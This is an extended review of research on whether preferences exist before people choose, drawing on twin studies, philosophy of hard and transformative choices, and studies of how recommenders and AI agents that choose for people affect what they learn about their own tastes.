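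Heritability estimates for food tastes are substantial. *Common genetic architecture underlying young children's food fussiness and liking for vegetables* puts the heritability of fussiness at 0.78 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.82), while the shared home accounts for only 0.05. For children aged three to five, *A Brief Review of Genetic Approaches to the Study of Food Preferences* reports ranges of 0.37 to 0.54 for liking vegetables and 0.51 to 0.53 for liking fruit. Parents usually supply the ratings at this age, and they may see identical twins as more alike than they are. *Genetic and environmental influences on food preferences in adolescence* (Smith, Fildes and colleagues, 2016) covers 2,865 twins aged 18 and 19, for whom this is less of a concern. Genes still influenced what they liked, but growing up in the same home no longer had a detectable effect.

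Simonson and Sela's *On the Heritability of Consumer Decision Making* (2011) applied the twin method to shopping. Its findings included a large heritable effect on the tendency to choose a compromise, or middle, option. Time's *Spend Too Much For Those Shoes?* raised the standard objection that people expect identical twins to think and behave alike and may make them do so. Simonson cautioned, in a report by Stanford GSB (2010), that people are "not born with a Prius gene". The tendency to choose the middle option is stable and partly inherited, but it is a way of constructing preferences rather than a lasting preference for any particular product, because which product is in the middle depends on what else is on the shelf.

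Genes may also influence preferences about risk and uncertainty more than earlier studies suggested. *An Analysis of Heritability in Preferences Using Behavioral Models of Decision Making* found this stronger influence by estimating twins' underlying preferences from choices with real rewards. Its explanation is that conventional measures exaggerate the effect of each twin's own experiences. If one twin presses the wrong button, the twins' scores differ, and the usual calculation counts that difference as an effect of those experiences.

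Heritability doesn't show that a taste existed before experience. A girl with a genetic sensitivity to bitterness might avoid vegetables, never get used to them and dislike them as an adult. Both her genes and her 20 years of avoiding vegetables would have contributed to the dislike.

### A brain signal before the choice

Tali Sharot, Benedetto De Martino and Raymond Dolan (2009), in *How Choice Reveals and Shapes Expected Hedonic Outcome*, looked for preferences that didn't show up in people's ratings. They scanned participants' brains while the participants imagined holidays in various places, and later had them choose between places they had rated equally. Activity in the caudate nucleus, a region involved in processing reward, was higher for the places they went on to choose, and this difference grew after the choice.

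Both sides can use this result. The later growth fits the view that choosing changes preferences, but the earlier difference means that people who rate two places equally may still like one more. The scale may have been too coarse to show it. However, people were already imagining each holiday when the scanner recorded the signal, so they may have formed the preference then, before they had to choose but after somebody had asked them to think about it.

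### What it would mean for a preference to exist

Whether the hiking-boot buyer preferred deep lugs before she had heard of them depends partly on what a preference is. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), Daniel Hausman argues that a preference is a mental ranking that takes into account everything the person considers relevant. Preferences and beliefs together explain what people choose. If the buyer picks a narrow boot because its label says "wide", she still prefers wide boots but has a false belief about this one. On this account, she had no preference about lugs when she entered the shop, because she had never compared them.

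Francesco Guala disagrees in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* (2019). He treats preferences as dispositions to choose, which different mechanisms can produce in different creatures. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and on this account the buyer could likewise have preferred deep lugs before she saw any. Simonson's inherent preferences fit this view. But a man who always takes the boot at eye level also has a disposition to choose, and nobody would say he had wanted that boot all along. To count as a preference for a particular boot, a disposition would have to stay the same when the display changed.

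Johanna Thoma's *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021) defends economists who use "preference" to describe a pattern of choices. Critics had objected that choices can't be interpreted without knowing the chooser's beliefs, as the example of the mislabelled boot shows. Thoma accepts that economists need to know how people understand their options, but argues that preference can still be a matter of behaviour. On this account, the students who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other have no hidden ranking. They have one pattern when choosing and another when pricing, and an economist can describe both.

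### The rational chooser inside

Many economists who accept that people choose inconsistently still want to judge policies by what people prefer. They try to work out what someone would have chosen with full information, attention and self-control, and treat that as her true preference. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016), in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, object that these economists imagine a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to think such an agent exists.

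A man in a cafeteria might pick cake when the cake is at the front of the counter, and fruit when the fruit is. Infante and colleagues argue that even with perfect memory, attention and self-control, he might still feel more like eating whichever he saw first, and that no principle of reasoning would settle which feeling he should ignore. So removing his errors wouldn't necessarily leave him with a single ranking of cake and fruit.

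Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that economists can correct people's mistakes without believing in an inner agent. They need only treat a choice as poor evidence of what would be good for a person when she was misinformed or not paying attention. This works for the buyer with the mislabelled boot, since anyone who corrects the label can see what she takes instead. It helps less with the cake, where nobody can point to a mistake. Liking for broccoli seems closer to the boot case, while the measurements of risk seem closer to the cake, since allowing for random error does not bring people's answers together.

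### Whether people improvise everything

Nick Chater, a cognitive scientist, goes further than Infante and colleagues. In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), he argues that people have no hidden beliefs or desires to report. He says they improvise an answer when asked, so quickly that they seem to be looking it up. One of his examples is the people who explained why they had chosen a face they had in fact turned down.

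Chater expects a good deal of stability, so steady answers don't refute him. He thinks people improvise by adapting what they said and did before, much as judges rely on precedents. A woman who rates security highly in 2008 and again in 2020 may have been giving similar answers all her adult life. His account also fits the findings that values are steadier in middle age, when people have more precedents to draw on, and that choices in unfamiliar gambling tasks are very unsteady.

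The tastes of twins are harder for Chater to explain. Fraternal twins who grow up together share many precedents, as identical twins do, yet their tastes in food are less alike. Chater could reply that genes shape bodily reactions, such as how bitter a sprout tastes, and that people improvise from those. But then something that influences what they will like exists before they answer. Guala could call it a preference, but Hausman could not, because a child who has never compared chocolate with broccoli has not ranked them yet.

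Precedents should also make improvised preferences last, and some do. Many people who didn't notice the card trick later chose the face they had originally rejected. But if Simon and colleagues are right that preferences built for one decision don't constrain the next, many improvised answers set no precedent, and something else must explain the consistency people show.

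## Choices that no existing preference can decide

A person can know what she values and still be unable to rank two options. She may understand both well and judge neither better. Or she may have to choose an option to find out what it is like, and by then it may have changed what she values.

### A pay rise that settles nothing

In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang considers a person who could become a lawyer or a philosopher. Law offers the financial security the person craves, and philosophy offers intellectual excitement. After careful thought, the person judges that neither career is better for her.

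Chang tests whether the careers are equally good by slightly improving one of them. Suppose the law firm raises its salary offer a little. The woman may reasonably judge that the law job, though better than before, still isn't better than philosophy. If the two careers had been equally good, the raise would have made law the better career, so they weren't equally good.

Chang calls this the Small Improvement Argument. If it is right, no single set of utilities can represent the woman's judgments. If law and philosophy were each worth 10 to her and the rise were worth 0.5, law with the rise would be worth 10.5 and should be better than philosophy, but she judges that it isn't.

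Chang concludes that the careers are "on a par". She means that they can be compared, and that the difference between them matters but favours neither. If they were equally good, the woman could reasonably toss a coin, which seems a poor way to choose a career.

### Unknown or vague instead

Chang describes a choice that leaves little to find out, in answer to the objection that one career may be better and the woman just hasn't worked out which. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and judges that neither tastes better to her right now. Whipped cream improves the pie, but she still doesn't judge it tastier than the sorbet. Chang argues that the taster has the authority to say what tastes better to her, so ignorance can't be what makes the choice hard. People may have slight leanings that they fail to report, as the brain scans of people imagining holidays suggested. But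 Chang can make the improvement bigger, with more cream and some cinnamon, until it should outweigh any such leaning.

John Broome and other philosophers think that "better" is vague in these cases, as "tall" is for someone of middling height. A small calculation shows how this could work. Score each career as

w × security + (1 − w) × excitement

where w is the weight on security. Give law 8 for security and 4 for excitement, and philosophy 4 and 8. The pay rise lifts law's security to 8.5. Suppose the woman's values don't fix w more precisely than somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6.

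| Weight on security | Law | Law with the rise | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.25 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 5.6 |

The rise makes law better at every weight, but even with it, law doesn't beat philosophy at every weight. Vague weights therefore produce the same pattern as parity. Ignorance would too, if one of these weights were correct and she didn't know which.

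Chang objects that if the matter were merely vague, the woman could settle it arbitrarily, and the choice itself would not be hard. Her objection depends on a judgment about how people ought to treat such choices. Someone who thinks the matter is vague could reply that an arbitrary decision still deserves some agonising when it determines the next forty years.

The careers may also not be comparable at all. Chang argues against this by imagining a philosophy job so bad that law is clearly better, then improving it a little at a time until it matches the real one. No small improvement seems able to make two comparable jobs incomparable, so Chang concludes that the real jobs must be comparable too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". It resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being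 a heap, yet removing grains one at a time eventually leaves a single grain, which is clearly not a heap.

The pay-rise test is therefore better evidence that some people have no precise ranking than that parity is the reason.

### Committing and drifting

When the woman's reasons don't favour either career, Chang thinks she can create a reason by committing herself to something one of the careers offers. Chang calls pay and intellectual excitement given reasons, because they count whether or not the woman decides that they should. If she commits herself to financial security, she gains a further, will-based reason to become a lawyer, and may then have most reason to choose law. Someone else in her position could commit to intellectual excitement and have most reason to choose philosophy.

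This looks like counting financial security twice. Chang raises a similar objection to Joseph Raz, who holds that wanting a pear can justify choosing it over a banana even when the two are incomparable. She defends her own view by arguing that one fact can supply two reasons if one has its source in the world and the other in the person's will. She also holds that willing can decide between options that are on a par, but can't give anyone a reason to commit murder.

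A person can also drift, taking the law job because it is the easiest path or will please her parents, without committing to anything it offers. Chang says many law students are drifters. She considers drifting rational too, since neither option is worse.

A commitment also constructs a preference, but in a different way from the choice experiments. People who came to prefer Greece after a meaningless button press had apparently mistaken the press for evidence of their taste, whereas the woman who commits to security knows that her reasons were balanced and deliberately adds to the reasons on one side.

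Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, concludes that an AI system can hardly ever infer from behaviour that two options are on a par. In Villiger's example, tennis and soccer are on a par for someone. If she commits to tennis, she keeps choosing it, as she would if she had always preferred it. If she drifts, she may play tennis one week and soccer the next, as though she were indifferent. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues more generally that AI agents which optimise for several objectives can't identify incommensurable options.

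For drifters, at least, an observer could learn more by applying the small-improvement test to repeated choices. Suppose a woman picks tennis over soccer half the time, and tennis with a free drink over plain tennis 95% of the time. Under the standard formula of value learning, the two sports have equal value and the drink adds about 3, so she should also pick tennis with a drink over soccer 95% of the time. If she still picks it only half the time, no fixed values in that formula fit her choices. This could mean parity, or just that she makes more mistakes when comparing unlike things. An observer couldn't run this test on career choices, because nobody makes them often enough.

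### What nobody can know beforehand

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that people can't rationally decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like for them. Nobody can try being a parent for a week, whereas a hiker can try on boots before deciding, and the players who bought made-up fruit learned a fruit's value from one purchase.

Paul begins with Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary knows everything science can teach about colour, but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees red, she learns what it is like. Paul argues that until then, Mary can't know whether seeing red will delight or frighten her, or how strongly. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they can learn only by having it. She thinks having a first child is such an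 experience, and that looking after nieces and nephews isn't similar enough to show people what it will be like.

Under standard decision theory, a person should choose the option with the highest expected value, measured by what each outcome is worth to her. Paul objects that a childless person has no value to assign to what parenthood would be like. She could still count the effects on her income or career, but the missing value might outweigh them all.

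Having a child can also be personally transformative, meaning it changes what the parent cares about most. A woman who loves going out may later prefer evenings at home with her daughter. She may have acquired this preference by becoming a parent, so it would be odd to say she discovered it.

### What other people can tell her

A childless woman can ask parents whether they are glad they had children. Paul accepts that surveys could guide her decision, but thinks following them would be strange. She cites research in which parents reported no greater well-being than people without children, though she describes the findings as mixed. If Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy, followed that evidence, she would have to ignore her own feelings and remain childless.

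Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, see nothing strange in this. If the surveys are good evidence, Sally has learned that her hope is less likely to come true than she thought. They point out that a person can know how good an experience would be without knowing what it is like. They imagine a free funfair attraction, the Mystery Closet, which gives people an experience they have almost certainly never had. Thousands have tried it and all say they greatly valued it, so Mary can reasonably conclude that she would too.

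Mixed reports are also useful. Suppose half of the people who try durian, a strong-smelling fruit, enjoy it and half feel slightly sick. If enjoying it would be worth 3 to Mary and feeling sick −2, trying it has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0.5, so she should try it unless she dislikes the risk. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew calls this the Fine-Graining Response because it divides "I eat durian" into more specific possibilities, such as "I eat it and enjoy it".

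Dougherty and colleagues report that Paul accepts testimony in simple cases like these but thinks the difficulty comes when people's reactions to an experience vary widely. They reply that conflicting evidence is a familiar problem in all sorts of decisions and has nothing to do with whether an experience is new.

According to Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, a 2022 meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. They might predict poorly in both cases, but the result counts against the idea that transformative choices pose a special difficulty.

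### Whose values count

Even accurate forecasts don't settle what a person should do if her values will change. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes struggling for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He knew he would dislike having less time for friends, but had seen new parents come to value time with their children more. He was unsure whether to decide by his present values or by those he might acquire.

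His answer is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves and take a weighted average of the values they place on each option. In one of his examples, Aneri is choosing between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. The conservation job suits her present values. Police training would probably make her value conformity more, and police work would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now.

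To put illustrative numbers on this, say conservation is worth 7 to her now and would still be worth 7 later if she chose it. Police work is worth 3 by her present values and 7.5 by the values she would acquire. If her present values have weight w and her later ones 1 − w, police work scores

3w + 7.5(1 − w) = 7.5 − 4.5w

This is more than 7 only if w is below one ninth. Aneri should therefore choose conservation unless her present values count for very little.

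The calculation assumes that 7 means the same to Aneri now as it will later, and it doesn't determine w. In a University of Bristol summary of the project, Pettigrew compares the method to combining several climate scientists' estimates of future sea level, and says that most of the book is about finding the right weights. Unlike the scientists, Aneri's selves aren't estimating a quantity that somebody can eventually measure.

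Another of his characters, Cheragh, will regret her decision whatever weights she uses. If she writes her novel, her literary standards will rise and she'll wish she hadn't. If she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she'll wish she had.

### What AI could add

Villiger asks how much AI could help a rational person with each type of choice. He assumes the AI draws correct conclusions from whatever relevant data exist, so the limits he finds don't come from poor software.

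In what he calls easy choices, a person can in principle rank the options. AI can find options faster, improve her estimates of what will happen and predict which options she would like. Taking the first good film that a streaming service suggests can be rational, because a longer search takes more time and effort. But a recommender can also make its predictions come true by changing what viewers like, since people tend to grow fonder of things they see often.

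Villiger follows Chang's account of hard choices and thinks AI can help a person commit. Someone torn between medicine and philosophy might talk to a chatbot and realise that she wants to be a person who takes responsibility for others. Or she might find a reason in the chatbot's text and adopt it as her own. But Villiger argues that if she simply asks which career to choose and obeys, she hasn't committed to anything.

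A person may find it hard to tell whether she is adopting a reason or obeying. In the face experiments, people sincerely gave reasons for preferring a face they had rejected, so finding a reason convincing doesn't show that it was a person's own. Villiger sets such errors aside by assuming that the person is rational.

He thinks AI cannot make a transformative choice rational, partly because the necessary data don't exist. Utility has no natural zero or unit, so knowing that parenthood is worth 50 to somebody else is useless without two fixed points that link their scale to the chooser's, as the freezing and boiling points of water link Celsius to Fahrenheit. Asking parents how much they like being parents avoids this problem, but people may mean different things by words such as "like". Inferring preferences from behaviour doesn't help either, because people who chose parenthood didn't know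 its value when they chose.

Some bioethicists have proposed a system that would predict a patient's wishes from her emails and posts and from data about other people. Villiger argues that, for a transformative choice such as becoming a parent, the system would only place her in a narrower group. Its prediction would reflect how parenthood turned out for others or how she values other things, not how she herself values parenthood.

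### Learning from similar people

Villiger holds these predictions to a stricter standard than he applies elsewhere. He allows someone who has never eaten shellfish to estimate her risk of an allergic reaction from the rate among other people, about 3%. Although that rate also describes a group, it is evidence about her. He also says that ordinary decisions can be rational despite approximation and ignorance.

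Rough fixed points may also be available. Suppose a father rates a week's holiday at 8, a bout of flu at 2 and parenthood at 9, while a childless woman rates the same holiday at 6 and the flu at 3. Halving his ratings and adding 2 converts them to her scale, where parenthood would rate 6.5 if she valued it as he does. The conversion assumes that the holiday and the flu are worth the same to both of them, which is hard to check. But with enough reports from people like her, the woman could at least make an informed guess. Villiger says he had earlier argued that testimony, together with reflection on one's desires, can make a transformative choice rational.

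A more serious weakness of the reports is that parents who say they are glad they had children can't compare their lives with the childless ones they would have had. Some may like parenthood more because they chose it, and few will want to say they wish their child didn't exist.

Better surveys might correct for some of this, but they couldn't settle how much weight the woman should give the values she would acquire as a parent. Villiger makes this point too, and it holds even if the predictions are perfect. Suppose the woman learns for certain that she would be glad to have had a child, but only because she would stop caring about much of what she loves now. She would still have to decide whether that is a reason to have one.

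## What people stop doing when an AI chooses for them

Most choices that people might hand to an AI matter less than whether to have a child. People choose boots, films, flights and dinners often enough to learn something about their tastes. If an AI chooses for them, what they miss depends on which parts of the choice it takes over.

### Five steps of a choice

A boot buyer notices what is on offer, weighs the options, chooses a pair, wears them and judges how well they suit her. She can form or discover preferences at any of these steps. She learns that soles have lugs by looking along the shelf. She may refine her values while comparing two pairs, and come to like one pair more because she picked it. Wearing the boots may show her that she likes a wide fit, if she thinks about why they feel good.

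The table shows who carries out each step with different kinds of help.

| Kind of help | Noticing options | Weighing them | Committing | Living with the result | Judging it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to her questions | buyer | buyer | buyer | buyer | buyer |
| A ranked list | mostly the list | buyer | buyer | buyer | buyer |
| A single recommendation | recommender | buyer, if she bothers | buyer | buyer | buyer |
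| An agent that asks before buying | agent | agent, though the buyer may check | buyer, with a tap | buyer | buyer |
| An agent that buys | agent | agent | agent | buyer | buyer, without having seen the alternatives |

People who have an AI agent buy something for them, such as a pair of boots, still get to use the product and can discover their tastes by using it. But they no longer form preferences by comparing options and picking one.

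Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, imagine a woman called Maya. Before she finishes her morning coffee, her AI agent has drafted a reply to her landlord, rebooked a cheaper flight to her sister's wedding, flagged a subscription she forgot to cancel and suggested a dinner that uses up her wilting vegetables. She approves all four with a tap. She will find out that evening whether she likes the dinner, but she won't learn how much she would pay to avoid an early departure, because she never compared the flights.

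In Sharot and colleagues' experiments, people came to like a holiday more only when they believed they had picked it themselves. Nobody in those experiments approved a suggestion, so the results don't settle whether tapping to approve one counts as choosing. Maya might feel that she chose the flight, or that she merely let it happen.

### Recommendations that people can ignore

Ranking options for people doesn't necessarily make them compare less. Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024) analysed a large randomised experiment at an online retailer and found that shoppers searched more and bought more when rankings were personalised.

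People may stop weighing their options sooner if they take a recommendation on trust. *Algorithm Overdependence* (Banker and Khetani, 2019) reports five experiments in which consumers surrendered to a program's recommendations because they believed it knew more about the subject than they did. Earlier research had mostly focused on the opposite mistake, in which people follow their own intuition when following a program would give a better result.

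Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, measured how recommendations affect people's choices and beliefs outside the laboratory. They ran their experiment on MovieLens, a free, non-commercial website where people rate films and receive predictions of how they would rate others. The site doesn't show or sell films, so its operators have no reason to push a film that a user won't enjoy.

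For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them into groups of three with similar predictions. They randomly assigned one film in each group to a set the site could recommend, one to a set it would only ask about, and one to a control set. When users visited the site, a survey showed them the titles and posters of ten films. For any they hadn't seen, it asked what rating they would expect to give and how certain they were. These questions reminded users of a film without recommending it, so the researchers could separate the effect of a reminder from that of a recommendation.

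The main analysis covered 1,006 people over about six months in 2021. By the stricter of two measures, they watched 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of the films the site only asked about and 3.2% of those it could recommend. (These figures leave out any group of three from which the site never showed a film.) A looser measure, based on when people entered ratings, gave 1.2%, 2.3% and 3.6%, so the effect of only asking about a film, which serves as a reminder, is less certain in size than the effect of recommending it. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the study, concludes that recommendations work more by informing people than by drawing their attention to films, particularly when people have less experience.

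Recommendations also led some people to weigh their options more. Recommending a film raised the chance that someone would open its details page by 4.5 percentage points, from a base of 1.2%. Merely asking people about a film made no difference.

On average, a recommendation changed neither how certain people were about an unseen film nor how close their expected rating was to the site's prediction. It did affect people who started out unsure, but only slightly. For the least certain viewers, the estimates imply that uncertainty fell by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that expected ratings moved about 0.05 points closer to the site's prediction on a five-point scale. The true effects may be larger, because the researchers could only ask again about films people still hadn't watched, and the people most persuaded by a recommendation had probably watched the film.

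People were about 3 percentage points less likely to watch a film if they were very uncertain about it than if they were very certain, though the films they were unsure about might have taught them most about their tastes. Recommendations increased viewing most for films that people already felt sure about.

Aridor and colleagues found some evidence that watching a film made people more certain about similar films, but no evidence that being recommended a film did. People seem to have treated a recommendation as information about that film alone, and to have learned about similar films only by watching one.

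### A viewer who always follows

MovieLens users watched only about 3% of the films the site recommended. Nobody could have watched them all, since each visit brought eight recommendations, but people still made their own choices. In *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning*, Rafieian and Zuo model someone who always watches what a recommender picks. She delegates the choice but still watches the film and finds out whether she enjoys it.

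Like the woman who always had coffee with a pastry, the viewer has fixed tastes that she is unsure of, in this case for features of films, and she updates her beliefs about them after every film. She can see some features in advance, such as the genre and running time, but discovers others, such as a surprise ending, only by watching.

Rafieian and Zuo compare this follower with an explorer, who has no recommender and picks films by a rule called Thompson sampling, after a 1933 paper by William Thompson. Before each choice, the explorer draws one possible set of tastes at random from her current beliefs about them, with likelier tastes coming up more often. She picks the film that would be best if those were her real tastes, even if it isn't the one she expects to like most, then watches it and updates her beliefs.

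Suppose she knows that comedies are worth 3.5 to her. She thinks westerns are worth about 3, but with a standard deviation of 1, because she has hardly seen any. Each evening she draws a random value from her beliefs about westerns and watches one if the draw is above 3.5, which happens about 31% of the time. Say her enjoyment of individual westerns also varies with a standard deviation of 1. If she watches three and they average 3, she becomes surer that westerns are worse than comedies, and the chance of picking another falls to 16%. After 15 with the same average, it is about 2%, so she has almost stopped experimenting. If the first three had averaged 4 instead, the chance would have risen to 69%.

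The recommender also learns by Thompson sampling, but it has two advantages. It has thousands of other people's ratings of the same films, which reflect the hidden features as well as the visible ones. It can also reduce the films to a few underlying factors, so it has less to learn about each new viewer. The viewer may have a head start because she knows something about her own tastes. Rafieian and Zuo assume that the recommender is designed only to please her.

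### Why following pays

The model measures performance by regret, which is the total enjoyment a viewer misses by not watching the best film for her each time. For the explorer, after T films,

gT ≤ regret ≤ gT + √(2(σ² + σₓ²)sHT)

and for the follower,

regret ≤ √(2σ²rH′T)

The most important term is g, the average gap between the best film for her and the best one she could identify from visible features alone. σ² is the variance of the noise, and σₓ² is the variance in enjoyment that comes from hidden features. The explorer has to learn about s visible features, and the recommender about r factors. H and H′ measure the explorer's and the recommender's initial uncertainty about which film is best. Each is zero if the best film is already known, and equals the natural logarithm of the number of films if nothing is known about which is best.

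The explorer's regret grows at least in proportion to T, even if she knows her tastes perfectly, because she keeps missing films whose appeal is hidden. The upper limit on the follower's regret grows only with the square root of T. If both watch four times as many films, the lower limit on the explorer's regret, gT, quadruples while the follower's upper limit only doubles, so with enough films the follower must have less regret.

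The gap is larger when there are more films to choose from. Suppose visible and hidden features each make a viewer's enjoyment vary from film to film with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With 20 films, the best one for her is on average 0.39 points better than the one she would pick from visible features. With 1,000 films, the difference is 0.67 points.

Rafieian and Zuo illustrate the result with a noise level of 0.5 and 40 factors, based on earlier work on film recommendations. With these figures and 1,000 films, a recommender that starts with no knowledge of the viewer is certain to have served her better, on average, than her own choices would have after about 310 films. In practice this could happen much sooner, because the calculation assumes the worst case for a viewer who follows recommendations and the best case for one who explores on her own.

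In the model, the viewer does better by following the recommender, even though searching takes no time or effort and the viewer has no trouble with self-control. But the explorer cannot learn about hidden features before watching. Real viewers read reviews, see trailers and ask friends, all of which would shrink g. A recommender that earned money by promoting certain films would also help less than this one.

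### What the follower can't do alone

Following a recommender's suggestions has a downside that the follower's regret doesn't capture. Rafieian and Zuo measure it as the loss she would suffer if the recommender were switched off for one evening and she had to choose for herself. They call this loss counterfactual regret.

Suppose the best film available is worth 5 to her. The recommender picks one worth 4.6, so her regret is 0.4. If she had always chosen for herself, she would have picked one worth 4.2, with a regret of 0.8. But after years of following the recommender, she would pick one worth only 4.0 without it, so her counterfactual regret is 1.0, even though her evenings have been better than if she had always chosen for herself.

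To see whether this happens with realistic tastes, Rafieian and Zuo used a public MovieLens dataset with over a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. They simulated viewers with the tastes of 400 people who had each rated more than 420 films. For each person, they set aside 20 films that person had rated and tested which of these the recommender and the simulated viewer would choose at each stage. Because they knew the real ratings of all 20, they could calculate regret without guessing how much the person would have liked an unseen film.

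The simulated viewers could see each film's average rating and 50 common tags, such as "great ending". The recommender used matrix factorisation, a standard method for finding patterns in many people's ratings.

In one test, Rafieian and Zuo kept each person's real viewing history and compared the recommender's picks with those of a simulated viewer who knew from the start how much she cared about all 51 features. The recommender soon did better. Viewers with moderately unusual tastes gained most, because average ratings already serve mainstream tastes well and other people's ratings reveal little about very unusual ones.

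Rafieian and Zuo then let the simulated viewers either choose what to watch (explorers) or follow the recommender (followers), and update their beliefs after each film. Followers had lower regret than explorers, but their beliefs about their own tastes moved more slowly from the common starting point. Beliefs can also move in the wrong direction, so counterfactual regret is better evidence of how much viewers learned. It was consistently higher for followers, which means that they would have made worse choices than explorers on their own.

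The researchers also made the recommender unavailable at random, so that followers sometimes had to choose for themselves. When it was unavailable 30% of the time, followers chose about as well on their own as explorers did, and their regret stayed close to that of people who always followed. Some versions of this setup did better than exploring alone on both regret and the quality of people's own choices.

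A few evenings can make such a difference because a viewer learns most from the first films of an unfamiliar kind. Suppose she starts equally unsure how much she likes thrillers and musicals, with a variance of 1 for each, and the noise also has a variance of 1. If the recommender gives her 20 thrillers, her variance falls to 1/21, or about 0.05, for thrillers and stays at 1 for musicals. If she instead watches 14 thrillers and six musicals, the variances are 0.07 and 0.14, so she knows almost as much about her taste for thrillers and far more about her taste for musicals.

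This benefit depends on what people do when the recommender is off. The simulated viewers experimented because their choices followed Thompson sampling. Real people might watch an old favourite instead, and the users in Aridor and colleagues' experiment tended to avoid films they were unsure about.

The simulation may also understate how much following affects learning. The simulated viewers could watch only films that the real person had chosen to see and rate. Under this learning rule, a viewer who watched the whole list once would end up with the same beliefs whatever order the films came in, so following could delay learning but not prevent it. A real streaming service has far more films than anyone can watch, so a follower might never see a musical.

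No real people followed a recommender's picks in this study, and Rafieian and Zuo suggest a long randomised experiment to check the results. They also assume that people learn about their tastes only by watching films, not by seeing what the recommender picks. The field experiment offers some support for this assumption, since recommending a film didn't make people more certain about similar ones.

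### Tastes that need time to grow

In Rafieian and Zuo's model, the follower likes musicals as much as she would have otherwise, but doesn't know it. If tastes grow with exposure, she might never come to like them.

*Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste*, a paper in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* by the University of Toronto economist Samsun Knight, models how people's tastes change when a program selects what they see or hear to maximise their engagement. In the model, as Dolan (2026) describes it in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, people enjoy an unfamiliar style more as they get to know it, up to a point, and then tire of it.

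Knight considers two kinds of program. The first treats high engagement as a sign that a work is good, without accounting for the familiarity created by its own past recommendations. When people ignore an unfamiliar style, the program rates that style as bad. Eventually it stops recommending anything new and repeats old favourites until people are bored. The second program accounts for the effects of familiarity but plans only for the short term, and it also offers too little variety.

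A made-up example shows why it matters how far ahead a program plans. Suppose a listener gets 7 points of enjoyment from each song in a familiar style. A new style gives her 3 points for the first song, then 4, 5, 6 and 7, and 8 for each song after that. Leaving boredom aside, ten songs in the familiar style are worth 70 points and ten in the new style 65, so a program that plans ten songs ahead will never play her the new style. Over 20 songs, the familiar style is worth 140 points and the new one 145, so a program that plans 20 songs ahead would switch.

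In Knight's simulations, listeners were better off in the long run when the program made moderate prediction errors, which exposed them to styles they hadn't yet learned to enjoy and gave them a rest from their favourites. A program that correctly predicts what they want tonight can still stop them from acquiring a taste for something else. Rafieian and Zuo's viewers, by contrast, have fixed tastes that the recommender predicts correctly, so they lose a little enjoyment when it is unavailable.

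Knight thinks hip-hop might never have caught on if Spotify had been as dominant in the 1980s as it is today, because many listeners disliked it at first. But in his model, a program controls everything people hear, whereas hip-hop also reached people through friends and parties. Knight recruited no participants, since the changes he describes could take decades. The model shows how short-sighted recommendations could stunt people's tastes, but not how often they do.

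### How much people would hand over

People already use AI widely for advice. Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, which found that more than 70% of ChatGPT conversations were not about work. Most conversations sought practical guidance, information or help with writing. Someone who asks which boots suit wide feet still has to choose the boots, so we can learn little about delegation from these figures.

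Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026 to find out how much they would delegate to AI. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios, five in each of nine areas of life, and gave each person one from every area. For each scenario, participants imagined that an AI system could do the whole task and said how much of the task they would want the AI to do.

| How much of the task people wanted the AI to do | Share of answers |
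|---|---|
| None | 16.0% |
| A little | 17.7% |
| A moderate amount | 25.6% |
| A lot | 25.8% |
| All of it | 15.0% |

People were most willing to delegate travel, where 21% of answers were "all of it", and communication, where 25% were. They were least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support, where 32% wanted the AI to do nothing and 10% wanted everything done by it.

These answers don't show how willing people are to hand over matters of taste. The travel scenarios included choosing a restaurant, but also tracking lost luggage, which doesn't involve forming a preference. On average, fewer than 60 people answered about each task, so Wheeler and colleagues did not compare individual tasks. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and most participants knew a good deal about AI. More than half used language models at least once a day.

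Everyone who wanted the AI to do something also described how it should work. The researchers could classify 2,156 of these answers. In 66% of them, participants asked for help or collaboration, in 48% they asked the AI to carry out the task itself, and in 26% they asked for both. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do much of the work while they keep control of important decisions. One participant wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to ask for approval before confirming. Participants explicitly asked to keep this kind of control in only 8.8% of answers, but the question didn't mention it, and others may have taken it for granted.

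A person who only approves the final appointment still commits to it, but she no longer notices the options and does little of the weighing. With a dentist's appointment, she probably loses little. If she did the same with restaurants, she would still learn which meals she liked, but would get less practice at deciding what she wanted.

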